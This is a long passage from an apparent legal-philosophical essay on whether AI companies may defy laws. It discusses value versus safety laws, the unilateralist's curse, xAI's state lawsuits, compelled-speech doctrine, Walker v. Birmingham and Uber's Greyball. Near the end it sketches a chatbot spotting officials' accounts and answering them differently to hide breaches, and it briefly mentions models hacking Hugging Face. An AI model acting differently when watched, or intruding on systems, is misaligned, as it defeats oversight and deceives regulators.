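| Permission does more good than harm if *W* exceeds | 2.1 × *L* | 4.2 × *L* | 0.32 × *L* |

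The last row comes from comparing a company that obeys every law with one that defies the laws it condemns. The chance that a given law is gravely wrong and that the company detects it is *p* × *d*, and defiance then avoids a cost of *W*. The chance that the law is sound and that the company condemns it anyway is (1 − *p*) × *f*, and defiance then causes a cost of *L*. The permission does more good than harm when

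*p·d·W* > (1 − *p*)·*f·L*

Under the ordinary standard, this means that 45*W* must exceed 95*L*, so obeying a gravely wrong law must do more than about 2.1 times as much harm as defying a sound one. The same reasoning qualifies Schauer's example. Letting his officials override the law produces 30 correct overrides and 70 mistaken ones, so it would be worthwhile if each correct override did more than about 2.3 times as much good as each mistaken one did harm.

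The strict standard is not always better, because it leaves the company obeying 20 gravely wrong laws instead of 5. This illustrates Schauer's observation in *Playing by the Rules* that reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Under the ordinary standard, the company defies 15 more gravely wrong laws but also 85.5 more sound ones, which is an improvement only if *W* is more than 5.7 times *L*. *W* covers only the harm that the company's own defiance prevents. If every other chatbot still gives the compulsory answer about assisted dying, one company's refusal may prevent only a small part of the harm Law A does.

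The results depend heavily on *p*. Suppose the courts strike down half of all gravely wrong laws before any company has to decide whether to obey. That leaves 25 gravely wrong laws and 950 sound ones. Under the ordinary standard, the share of defied laws that are gravely wrong then drops from 32 percent to 19 percent, the same drop as when the company wrongly condemns twice as many sound laws. Good courts therefore weaken the case for defiance even if they miss some bad laws. Limiting the permission to one type of law can raise *p*. If half of all laws that make a chatbot assert the state's moral opinion as its own are gravely wrong, a company allowed to defy only laws of that type would be right 90 percent of the time it defied one, under the ordinary standard.

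### Different costs for value laws and safety laws

The inequality has no term for a law's subject, but *f* and *L* could still differ between value laws and safety laws. Developers' technical knowledge may lower *f* for safety laws, but self-interest may raise it, since those laws are often expensive to follow. A company may wrongly condemn a value law because its executives dislike the politics behind it.

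*L* may differ even more, because mistakes about safety laws usually put more outsiders at risk. To weigh that harm against the good done by defying bad laws, suppose the company uses its ordinary standard and is four times as likely to condemn a sound value law as a sound safety law. Suppose also that a mistake about a safety law does 20 times as much harm, and that the other quantities are the same for both kinds of law.

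| | Value laws | Safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| Sound laws condemned (*f*) | 20% | 5% |
| Cost of defying a sound law (*L*) | 1 unit | 20 units |
| Cost of obeying a gravely wrong law (*W*) | 10 units | 10 units |
| Good done by defiance, per 1,000 laws | 450 units | 450 units |
| Harm done by defiance, per 1,000 laws | 190 units | 950 units |

The permission is worth having for value laws and harmful for safety laws, even though the company judges safety laws more accurately. It would be worthwhile for safety laws only if the company condemned fewer than about 2.4 percent of the sound ones.

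However, these figures do not justify a complete ban on defying safety laws, because defiance would do 300 units of good and 190 units of harm if the company applied the strict standard to those laws. So someone who accepted figures like these should let companies defy either kind of law but require much stronger evidence before they defy a safety law. The developer in the hospital example could provide that evidence, since it can show exactly how publication would help an attacker.

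The figures would also vary within each category. If *L* were 20 units instead of one for value laws like the ban on religious discrimination in tenant ratings, defiance would do 3,800 units of harm for every 450 units of good. A late statement about a company's major owners might do less than one unit of harm. A legislature or court could therefore use the inequality to decide how cautious companies should be about a particular type of law, but it would have to estimate the harms for that type rather than for value laws or safety laws as a whole.

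### Ten companies deciding separately

A standard that seems strict enough for one company may be too loose for an industry. Suppose ten companies independently consider the same sound law, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly condemning it. The chance that all ten obey is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one defies the law is about 40 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several agents can do something that affects everybody, whatever the others think. In their model, no agent is selfish or biased. Each estimates the value of the action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each agent has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking a bad action for a good one, the chance that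 at least one of four agents acts is about 50 percent. The average of many estimates tends to be accurate, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth as the number of agents grows.

One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Many people could have introduced rabbits, and only one had to misjudge the consequences for the damage to occur.

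The curse is worst when the first company to act does all the damage. Suppose a safety law forbids developers to publish the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons. Once one company has published such weights, the other nine protect very little by keeping theirs secret. Breaching Law B's reporting duty does less damage, because the state office still gets reports from the other companies. Similarly, if one company defies Law A, the legislature's answer still reaches everyone who uses a compliant chatbot. In the hospital example there may be no curse, because only the developer whose model the attacker used would have to file a report.

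Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position should become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it.

One option is for the agents to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. For example, AI companies could compare records of how often their three-day reports had named the wrong cause. But people can share all their evidence and still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information might itself be dangerous.

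Agents can also correct for the curse individually. Each asks what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the risk that the winner has overpaid. In one version of the model, where the typical error is 1, an agent should act only if it estimates the value at above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. The strict standard in the invented model would have a similar effect. If ten companies each condemn only 1 percent of sound laws, the chance that at least one defies a given sound law is about 10 percent. A group can also be strict and still miss few gravely wrong laws. If each company independently detects 60 percent of them, at least one of the ten will almost certainly detect any given one.

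The remaining approach is to act on the group's judgment while still disagreeing with it. Agents could hold a majority vote, guess how such a vote would go, or follow existing institutions such as laws. Following the law would mean obeying both Law A and Law B, though Bostrom and colleagues admit that this may sometimes mean deferring to biased procedures. If the ten companies voted instead, and their errors were independent, the chance that six or more would wrongly condemn the same sound law would be less than one in 300,000. However, Bostrom and colleagues ask whether the vote should include everyone affected by the action. For an ordinary law, those people already elected the legislature that passed it, so including them would largely return the companies to obeying the law.

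The principle of conformity could also prevent some valuable disobedience. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, and most others with access would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote including outsiders might have favoured him. They also say it is not clear that conformity would have made history better, and suggest that people may remember lone dissenters' successes more readily than their failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, overstates this as a concession that the historical record does not support their principle. Ellsberg's case is a better precedent for a company that publishes something the public needs to know than for one that withholds incident reports.

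The 40 percent figure assumes that the companies make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely. AI companies may take advice from the same law firms and read one another's public statements, and an expensive safety rule costs them all money. If their judgments were perfectly correlated, the chance that any company defied a given sound law would be only 5 percent, but when one defied it, all ten would. The average number of companies defying a sound law is 0.5 in both cases. Correlation would therefore make a ban on publishing dangerous weights safer, because a breach by any company would be less likely and the first breach does most of the damage. It could make a reporting law more fragile, since the state office can cope far better with one company failing to report than with ten. It would also make a vote among the companies nearly useless, because companies with the same mistaken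 belief would all vote the same way.

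## Whether value laws can be told apart from safety laws

Permission to defy value laws, or a narrower group of them, is useful only if people can tell which laws it covers. Law A and Law B are easy to tell apart because only Law A dictates an opinion. Real laws are harder to classify because they often combine several duties, and because the people fighting over a law describe it in whatever way helps their side.

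xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (since renamed SpaceXAI), has challenged three state laws since December 2025: a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, a California law on training data and a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools. These are lawsuits and not defiance. xAI went to court in each state before the law took effect, and it did not have to break any of the laws to get a hearing. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the Colorado case, relies on Supreme Court decisions that let a company sue once it has a well-founded fear of enforcement. The cases don't show that a company may disobey a law, but they have produced detailed arguments about what kind of law each one is.

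### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's SB 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a school place. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours a person or group. They also had to disclose these risks to the businesses using their systems, the public and the state attorney general. Each violation could cost $20,000.

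The law's definition of discrimination excluded the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", for example by widening an applicant pool. xAI built much of its case on this exemption. In its complaint of April 9, 2026, it called the law an effort to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". xAI argued that because the law forbade some differential treatment and allowed other kinds, a developer would have to work out which kinds the state favoured and alter its chatbot to match. It said this would compel speech on contested subjects, particularly racial justice. xAI also claimed that the law regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague to follow and denied people equal protection.

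The exemption can't support so much of the argument. It allowed developers to do something but did not require it, so a developer that wanted to avoid diversity programmes could have ignored the exemption and still obeyed the law. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the law did not expressly require companies to "embed ideological bias", a phrase from a presidential order criticising the law.

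The duty of care gave xAI a better argument. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of applicants from one ethnic group and 40 percent from another, although it predicts repayment equally well for both. One developer might think the gap is fair because the model treats people with the same record alike. Another might attribute the gap to past discrimination and adjust the model to narrow it. Colorado's law covered only *unlawful* impact, so it did not require equal approval rates, but a cautious developer might have narrowed the gap anyway to avoid liability. The model would then reflect the second developer's view of fairness.

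To that extent the duty was a value law. It was also safety regulation, because a biased system can deny people a home or a job and the legislature wanted to prevent this. A law counts as a value law because of its subject and as safety regulation because of its purpose, so it can be both, as anti-discrimination rules usually are. Anyone who would let companies defy value laws but not safety regulation therefore has to say whether companies may defy a law that is both.

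The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side on April 24. It claimed that the law violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional effects on groups defined by race or sex, while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. One official said that such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The legal claim was narrower. It concerned unequal treatment of people, and would have been the same if the law had covered only software that sorts loan applications and never expresses an opinion. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the intervention as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI.

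The law changed before the court decided whether xAI was right. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser had asked the court to suspend the case because legislators might amend or replace the law. A magistrate judge agreed on April 27. He protected companies from penalties for anything they did until 14 days after the court's ruling on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking enforcement while a case continues.

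The legislature then replaced SB 24-205 with SB 26-189, which the state House passed by 57 votes to 6 on May 9. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* explains that the new law replaces the earlier law's broad anti-discrimination framework with narrower transparency duties. From January 1, 2027, developers must give documentation to the businesses that use their systems. According to the Colorado Department of Law (2026), those businesses must notify consumers and explain adverse outcomes. Consumers can correct the personal data behind a decision and sometimes have a person review the decision.

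xAI's suit lasted longer than the law it challenged. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the April order also covers amending legislation and bars enforcement until the state finishes its rules and the court rules on xAI's challenge. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for October 26, so the case was still on hold then.

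It is hard to say how much the suit contributed to the change. When xAI sued, nobody had introduced a bill to amend the law in that year's session, and a month later one had passed the House. But the governor had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and in August 2025 Weiser had called the law "really problematic". In any case, the duty of care never took effect, and xAI avoided it without breaking any law.

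### Washington's complaint about ideological state laws

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, published a proposed policy statement about AI systems that pursue hidden ideological aims. The FTC (2026) reasoned that AI companies have led users to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model towards another objective may be deceiving them, which federal law forbids. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives the agency's example of a company that trains a model to correct what it regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary errors don't count as deception under the proposal, and a company can protect itself by prominently telling users what its model's objective is.

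The FTC then applied this theory to the states, saying that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the state law requires conduct federal law treats as deceptive. It named Colorado as an example of a state that appears to coerce companies into advancing its ideological objectives. Colorado's legislature had already repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination, as Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) points out. The FTC acknowledged the revision in a footnote but said that the new law "poses many of the same concerns", PPC Land reports. Arnold & Porter explain that the FTC worries developers might still be liable when customers use their products in a discriminatory way, and might distort their models' outputs to reduce that risk.

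On this theory, a law can be ideological because of how companies may react to it, even if it mentions no opinion. This test is far too broad, because any liability rule puts some pressure on outputs. A developer liable for harmful medical advice, for example, may also make its model more cautious than users expect. If such pressure were enough to make a law a value law, most rules on repairing harm from AI would be value laws, and a permission to defy value laws would cover much of what the symmetry objection is meant to protect.

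The FTC's proposal also has a version of the fault the agency finds in Colorado's law. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Stateline that a federal effort to dictate what counts as "neutral" or "accurate" output raises its own worries about compelled speech. The FTC can reply that companies may keep any outlook they like if they are open about it, which makes the proposal look more like ordinary consumer protection, but Colorado could equally well describe its own law that way. The FTC would also still have to decide which objectives are ideological, and Arnold & Porter expects companies to argue that terms such as "objectivity" are too vague to enforce.

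A policy statement does not create new legal duties, and no court has tested the FTC's theory. Even if the theory is right, a company could often satisfy both governments by adjusting its model for Colorado and telling users so, though how detailed that notice must be is unclear. The proposal therefore gives companies little excuse for disobeying Colorado's law.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

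Minnesota's HF 1606 bans AI tools that add a realistic "intimate part" to a picture that did not show one, such as a tool that makes a nude version of a classmate's photo. Each violation carries a penalty of $500,000, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, arguing that the ban restricts speech because of its content and is overbroad because it also covers a substantial amount of lawful expression. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is critical of such tools but agrees that the law was not narrowly tailored.

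The court has not ruled on xAI's free speech claim. xAI asked for an emergency order on July 29, three days before the law was due to take effect. The judge refused it on July 31, reasoning that xAI was unlikely to be facing immediate harm if it had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On September 4 he also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the same delay. He added that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and concluded "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed the same day.

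A company might defend defying a law by saying that no court would rule before the law caused harm. The Minnesota ruling shows that a company can create this urgency itself by suing late, which is one weakness of the excuse.

HF 1606 is safety regulation because it protects people from sexual images that others make of them. A law's moral basis doesn't make it a value law, though a critic could argue that HF 1606 is one because it makes a system act on a moral view about such images. Nearly every prohibition rests on a moral view. A rule against helping poisoners rests on the view that murder is wrong, but few people would say that it imposes an outlook on a chatbot. A law's effect on outputs doesn't make it a value law either.

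### Factual disclosure and forced opinion

American courts draw a more careful distinction among laws that compel speech. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld a duty to mention the costs because the state had required only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his services. The Court contrasted this with dictating what people must think about politics or religion, which it had condemned in the flag-salute case.

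*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), by contrast, concerned a value law. California had ordered social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content, including hate speech and disinformation. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that a platform's existing terms of service might be ordinary commercial speech. But it found that reporting on the state's chosen categories would make a company convey its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", and held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional.

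A company's view of hate speech is also a fact about that company, which it could report truthfully. The court's distinction therefore depends on how contested the subject is and whether the company has to describe itself in terms the state has chosen, as well as on whether the statement is fact or opinion.

Whether a law is a value law or a safety law affects how much the state must do to defend it. Courts use three main tests.

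| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that compel or restrict speech because of its content | The law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Restrictions on commercial speech, and compelled commercial speech that does not meet *Zauderer*'s conditions | The law directly advances a substantial interest and does not go much further than necessary |
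| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

The choice of test could decide a challenge to Law B. Under *Zauderer* review, the state would only need to show that reports within 72 hours reasonably help it to warn others. Under intermediate scrutiny, it would have to explain why a looser deadline would work much less well. Under strict scrutiny, a company could argue that a less burdensome rule, such as a confidential telephone call followed by a later report, would protect the public equally well. Law A would almost certainly face strict scrutiny and fail, because the legislature could publish its opinion of assisted dying without using a company's chatbot.

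### The challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has required developers since January 1, 2026 to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. It must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic (machine-generated) data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

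xAI suggested that worries about bias in AI had partly motivated the law, which would help it argue that the law was controversial. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, replies that the law does not ask developers to report on bias or on measures against it. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted fairly general summaries without apparent difficulty, which made it harder to believe that complying would expose valuable secrets. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI posted a disclosure too, so it seems to have complied with the law, or at least tried to, while fighting it in court.

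District Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He found the trade-secret claim too general, because xAI had not shown that it had unique datasets or methods that disclosure would destroy, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. On the speech claim, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that xAI was unlikely to win. He also distinguished the case from *X Corp.*

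Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) defends that distinction and asks the appeals court to go further by applying *Zauderer* review. The group compares the summaries to a list of ingredients and stresses that developers write them in their own words and may add any explanation they like, whereas the law in *X Corp.* made platforms take a position on disputed categories. The law's topics support the comparison, because the size and source of a dataset are not matters of political opinion, though the group is arguing for California and so describes AB 2013 as modestly as it can.

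The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision by November 28. AB 2013 remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question also matters for the moral debate. If a state demanded every internal message a company's staff had ever written about abortion, the company could comply without saying anything false, but staff might become afraid to discuss the subject.

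### How a ruling could reach safety laws

xAI's appeal threatens more than training-data summaries because of the rule it wants the court to adopt. Sokhansanj explains that xAI would confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. A safety framework is not an advertisement, and a developer that reports an incident to a state office is not proposing to sell it anything. If the court accepted either limit, the disclosure duties in SB 53 would lose the protection of the lenient test and might face strict scrutiny. The same reasoning would threaten many financial, environmental and health disclosures.

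Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws at risk. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but judges there could adopt its reasoning. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness alone would threaten these laws less, and SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets. Even a ruling that kept intermediate scrutiny would give companies firmer grounds to sue than the more relaxed *Zauderer* review. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for *Zauderer* review on the ground that accurate product information helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens.

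SB 53 might survive strict scrutiny. California's interest in preventing an incident that kills more than 50 people is much stronger than its interest in helping consumers compare chatbots, though the state would find it harder to show that each of the law's duties is tightly fitted to that purpose. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that joined the brief for California, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was probably "pretty low".

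A climate disclosure case suggests how the Ninth Circuit might block only part of a safety law. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, on November 9, 2026, the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If rules that require forecasts of risk are easier to challenge than rules that require records of what a company has done, Law B's incident reports would be more likely to survive than its safety framework, in which a company must describe how dangerous a model might be.

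*X Corp.* supports the same conclusion. A developer could argue that SB 53 makes it discuss "catastrophic risk" in state-defined categories, much as platforms had to discuss hate speech. That comparison is weaker for most of a safety framework than for the parts that ask a company to judge the more speculative dangers. People disagree about how likely a model is to escape control, but a developer can describe its tests and precautions without taking a side, and whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is mainly a technical question.

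### Using the courts' distinction as a moral line

If companies may defy only laws that force them to make a controversial statement, the courts' existing distinction seems to be a way to identify those laws. Because many laws contain several duties, the distinction is easiest to apply to each duty separately.

| Duty | What it demands | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Law A | The state's answer to a disputed moral question | Forced opinion |
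| Law B, incident reports | An account of what happened | Factual disclosure |
| Law B, safety framework | The company's own account of risks and precautions | Mostly factual disclosure, but open to dispute |
| Colorado SB 24-205, duty of care | Care over how a system treats people | Neither |
| Colorado SB 24-205, disclosures | An account of known risks of discrimination | Open to dispute, since the state defined a politically charged category |
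| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices, corrections and human review | Notices are factual disclosure; the rest is neither |
| California AB 2013 | A summary of training data | Factual disclosure |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | No tools that create nude images of this kind | Neither |

The framework and reporting duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 belong in the same category as Law B's. The Illinois audit requirement mostly obliges the company to let someone else check its work, so it belongs with the duties that are neither value nor safety duties.

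The table contains several duties of this last sort, including the most disputed part of Colorado's first law. The distinction covers only what companies have to say, so it cannot divide all AI law into two kinds. Deciding whether a company may defy a rule about what a system does requires another test, such as the risk to outsiders.

Even for speech, the legal line sometimes differs from the moral one. In 2018 the Supreme Court considered a California law that made certain pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The notice was true, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is so controversial. It would probably also refuse to apply *Zauderer* to a law that made chatbots say "The legislature has resolved that assisted dying is always wrong." But a company could say that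 honestly, so its moral objection to the law would be much weaker than its legal one.

Borrowing the idea of controversy is also risky. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected a compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because reputable scientific bodies disagreed about the danger. That is sensible when the state writes the warning. But if controversy alone allowed developers to defy a law, a developer could help create the controversy by paying for research that disputed a danger. Courts limit this problem by looking at the specific statement a company must make, not just the general topic. For example, a company required to report the theft of a model's weights would be reporting a fact, even if experts disagreed about AI risk.

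The legal question also differs from the moral one. A disclosure law that falls outside *Zauderer* may still be upheld if the state justifies it more fully. AB 2013 survived intermediate scrutiny at the preliminary stage. If companies were allowed to disobey any disclosure law that fails *Zauderer*'s lenient test, they could defy laws that courts would go on to uphold.

A better moral test keeps only the idea of forced opinion from the legal test. A law passes if a company that rejects the legislature's view could comply by saying only things it believes. Law A fails, but Law B, AB 2013 and the disclosure duties in both Colorado laws pass. Even the law in *X Corp.* would pass, since a platform could truthfully report that it had no policy on hate speech, although the court had good reasons to distrust a state that asked about such policies.

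This line is workable, but it would give companies very little permission to defy the laws they have fought over. None of the real duties in the table makes a company assert an opinion it rejects. xAI came closest to showing otherwise in Colorado, but its best argument was about how a model would treat people rather than what the model would have to say.

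## Whether a company can judge its own exception

Any permission to defy a law, even one limited to forced opinions, needs somebody to decide when it applies. If the company that wants to disobey decides alone, it is judging its own case, which an old principle of law and political philosophy forbids. The principle applies even though the company might judge correctly, because the other side would still want a judge with no stake in the dispute.

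### Locke's umpire

John Locke gave the best-known philosophical defence of the principle in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He imagines people without a government who are bound by moral rules and may each punish anyone who breaks them. Locke concedes that this would go badly, because self-love makes people favour themselves and their friends, while anger makes them punish others too harshly. He proposes that people give up their private judgment of disputes and let the community act as umpire, applying known rules to everyone alike. On this view, a company may say that Law A is wrong, but it may not decide for itself that the law doesn't bind it.

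Locke left some room for private judgment. He used the same principle against absolute monarchs, who judge their own cases whenever a subject complains about them. He also thought that people could stop deferring to courts that openly perverted justice, and that in the end they must judge for themselves whether a government has betrayed its trust. These exceptions are for people who have no impartial judge to appeal to, so they do not cover a company that can take Law A to an independent court.

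### The Birmingham marchers

In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the principle to people who had a much better reason to disobey than most companies have. In April 1963 a group of Black ministers, including Martin Luther King Jr., planned to march against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, on Good Friday and Easter Sunday. A city ordinance required a permit. When a representative asked for one, Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner of public safety, told her he would "picket" her over to the city jail. Two days before Good Friday, the city persuaded a state judge to issue an injunction, a court order that forbade marching without a permit. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Walker v. City of Birmingham (1967)*, the protesters had no notice of the hearing and no lawyer at it.

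The ministers announced that they would disobey the injunction, and marched. On the Monday after Easter they asked the judge to lift it, but he refused to consider whether it violated their right to free speech, because they had not raised the question before marching. He sentenced them to five days in jail and a $50 fine.

The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. Justice Potter Stewart accepted that the ordinance and the injunction both raised serious constitutional questions, but wrote that the ministers should have taken those questions to the Alabama courts first, since no man can be judge in his own case, "however righteous his motives". Someone who disobeys a court order without first challenging it cannot argue afterwards that the order was invalid. Lawyers call this the collateral bar rule, as Harvard's *Critical Legal Readings of Walker v. Birmingham* explains.

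The people punished in *Walker* had a just cause and were right about the law. In 1969 the Court struck down the Birmingham ordinance in a case brought by Fred Shuttlesworth, another of the ministers. Stewart wrote that opinion too, and he used the record from *Walker* to show that the city would never have given the marchers a permit. The ministers had said in 1963 that Alabama's courts would not treat them fairly, so they could have claimed Locke's exception for people without an impartial judge.

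Chief Justice Earl Warren, who dissented, denied that the ministers had judged their own case. They had decided to march, but they had not fled or refused to appear in court, and they had let judges decide whether they had been entitled to march. Warren compared them to people who break a statute to test it and accept the penalty if they lose.

Stewart's best reply is that courts had applied the same rule to segregationists. When a federal court ordered a high school in Clinton, Tennessee, to desegregate, a man named Kasper campaigned to drive the Black students out. He told a crowd that the restraining order against him meant nothing. If sincere conviction excused the ministers, it would excuse Kasper too, which is the symmetry objection again. But Warren's approach is in effect a fact-based permission with a court deciding the facts. It would excuse only people who defied an order that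 a court later finds invalid, so it could have freed the ministers and still convicted Kasper if the order against him was valid.

*Walker* concerned a court order, whereas Law A and Law B are statutes. The decision does not stop an AI company from breaking a statute to test it, and Warren pointed out that courts have sometimes required people to do so. But if the state attorney general obtained an injunction ordering a company's chatbot to give the legislature's answer on assisted dying, the company would have to obey the injunction while appealing.

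Stewart also left open two possible exceptions. He said the injunction was not "transparently invalid", and that the case would have been quite different if the ministers had gone to court first and met with delay or frustration. So even on his view, a company that had tried the courts and got no answer would have a better case than one that had never tried.

### Whether safety rules tempt companies more

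The principle is about having a stake in the result. In *In re Murchison* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court said that nobody may try cases in which they have an interest, and that the law tries to prevent even the probability of unfairness. *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) extended this to a village mayor who tried traffic offences. The mayor did not keep the fines, but they provided much of the village's income. The test was whether his position would tempt an average person to judge unfairly. An executive deciding whether an expensive rule is unjust is in a similar position, even if she receives none of the money the company saves by ignoring it.

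A company that condemns a value law is more likely to be sincere than one that condemns a safety rule. Safety rules cost money and delay products, so companies have a financial reason to find them unjust, whereas value laws mostly offend people's convictions.

Some evidence supports the premise about cost. In August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Fortune (2026). But a large developer might also have reason to welcome strict rules. In the same article, Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said that smaller competitors might find it harder to absorb the costs. A company in OpenAI's position could therefore have a financial motive to judge a safety rule too favorably.

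Value laws can also be expensive. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million subscribers who each pay $200 a year, and 2 percent of them leave because they dislike being lectured about assisted dying. Law A would then cost the company $40 million a year. Suppose also that preparing Law B's reports on time costs $2 million in staff. The company would have a much stronger financial reason to condemn Law A than Law B.

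Defying Law A might even be profitable. If every rival complied, the one chatbot that still gave both sides would attract users who wanted a balanced answer, and the company could present its refusal as a matter of principle. A company that filed its incident reports late would get no such publicity. Nobody can therefore infer that a refusal is sincere just because the law is about values, though good publicity doesn't prove that it is insincere.

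Under Law B, a company also has more at stake than the cost of staff. A report can lead to an investigation, lawsuits and lost customers, and is likely to when the incident is serious. The company therefore has the strongest incentive to exempt itself from reporting when the public most needs the report.

Whether outsiders can check the company's reasoning is a better basis for distinguishing cases than the size of the temptation, which doesn't reliably separate value laws from safety laws. Anyone can read Law A and decide whether the company's complaint about it is fair. But if the company says that an incident was too minor to report, it has a stake in that judgment and holds the evidence, so nobody else can correct its bias. This makes self-certification particularly dangerous for disclosure rules, but it would be just as dangerous for a value law where outsiders couldn't check the company's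 reasoning, such as a ban on religious discrimination inside a private tenant-rating system.

### Why shareholders are a weak check

Corporate law could in theory restrain directors who excuse their own company's lawbreaking, because courts treat an intentional violation as a breach of the directors' duties of good faith and loyalty. Pollman argues that these duties are poorly suited to this. Shareholders hold the right to enforce them, but they may be unable to see what the company is doing, and they benefit when breaking the law raises profits. If ignoring a rule saves $10 million and risks a $1 million fine, few shareholders will sue to make the company obey. The people the rule protects may own no shares, which leaves them no right to enforce the directors' duties.

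One of Pollman's examples of corporate disobedience is a cereal manufacturer that put health claims about fibre on its boxes despite regulations, and she thinks such conduct has sometimes led to useful changes in the law. Her argument shows that the check inside the company is weak, not that companies usually misjudge. She suggests that people assessing a violation ask, among other things, whether the company acted openly and whether it was trying to clarify or change the law before officials took action against it.

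### Uber's hidden cars

Uber did badly on openness. In March 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to avoid officials who were trying to catch it operating illegally. Uber had started service in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without the city's approval, and inspectors posed as passengers to gather evidence. Uber identified their accounts from clues such as credit cards linked to police credit unions, then showed the inspectors imaginary cars or no cars in the app.

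Uber said that the tool denied rides to people who violated its terms of service, including opponents who worked with officials on secret stings and people who wanted to harm drivers. It soon promised to stop using the tool against local regulators. Uber's supporters could add that many taxi rules protected existing taxi firms more than passengers, and that many cities later changed their rules to allow services like Uber's. This is a reasonable argument for running the service openly and challenging the rules, but it does not justify hiding the cars, because that kept inspectors from collecting the evidence that someone other than Uber would have needed to decide the matter.

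An AI company could use the same method to evade a value law. Its chatbot could identify accounts that belonged to state officials and give them the legislature's answer on assisted dying, while giving everyone else both sides. Breaches of Law A are usually easy to discover, but a company can make them harder to discover by deliberately hiding them. An official could still find the breach by using someone else's account.

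### OpenAI's reading of its own rule

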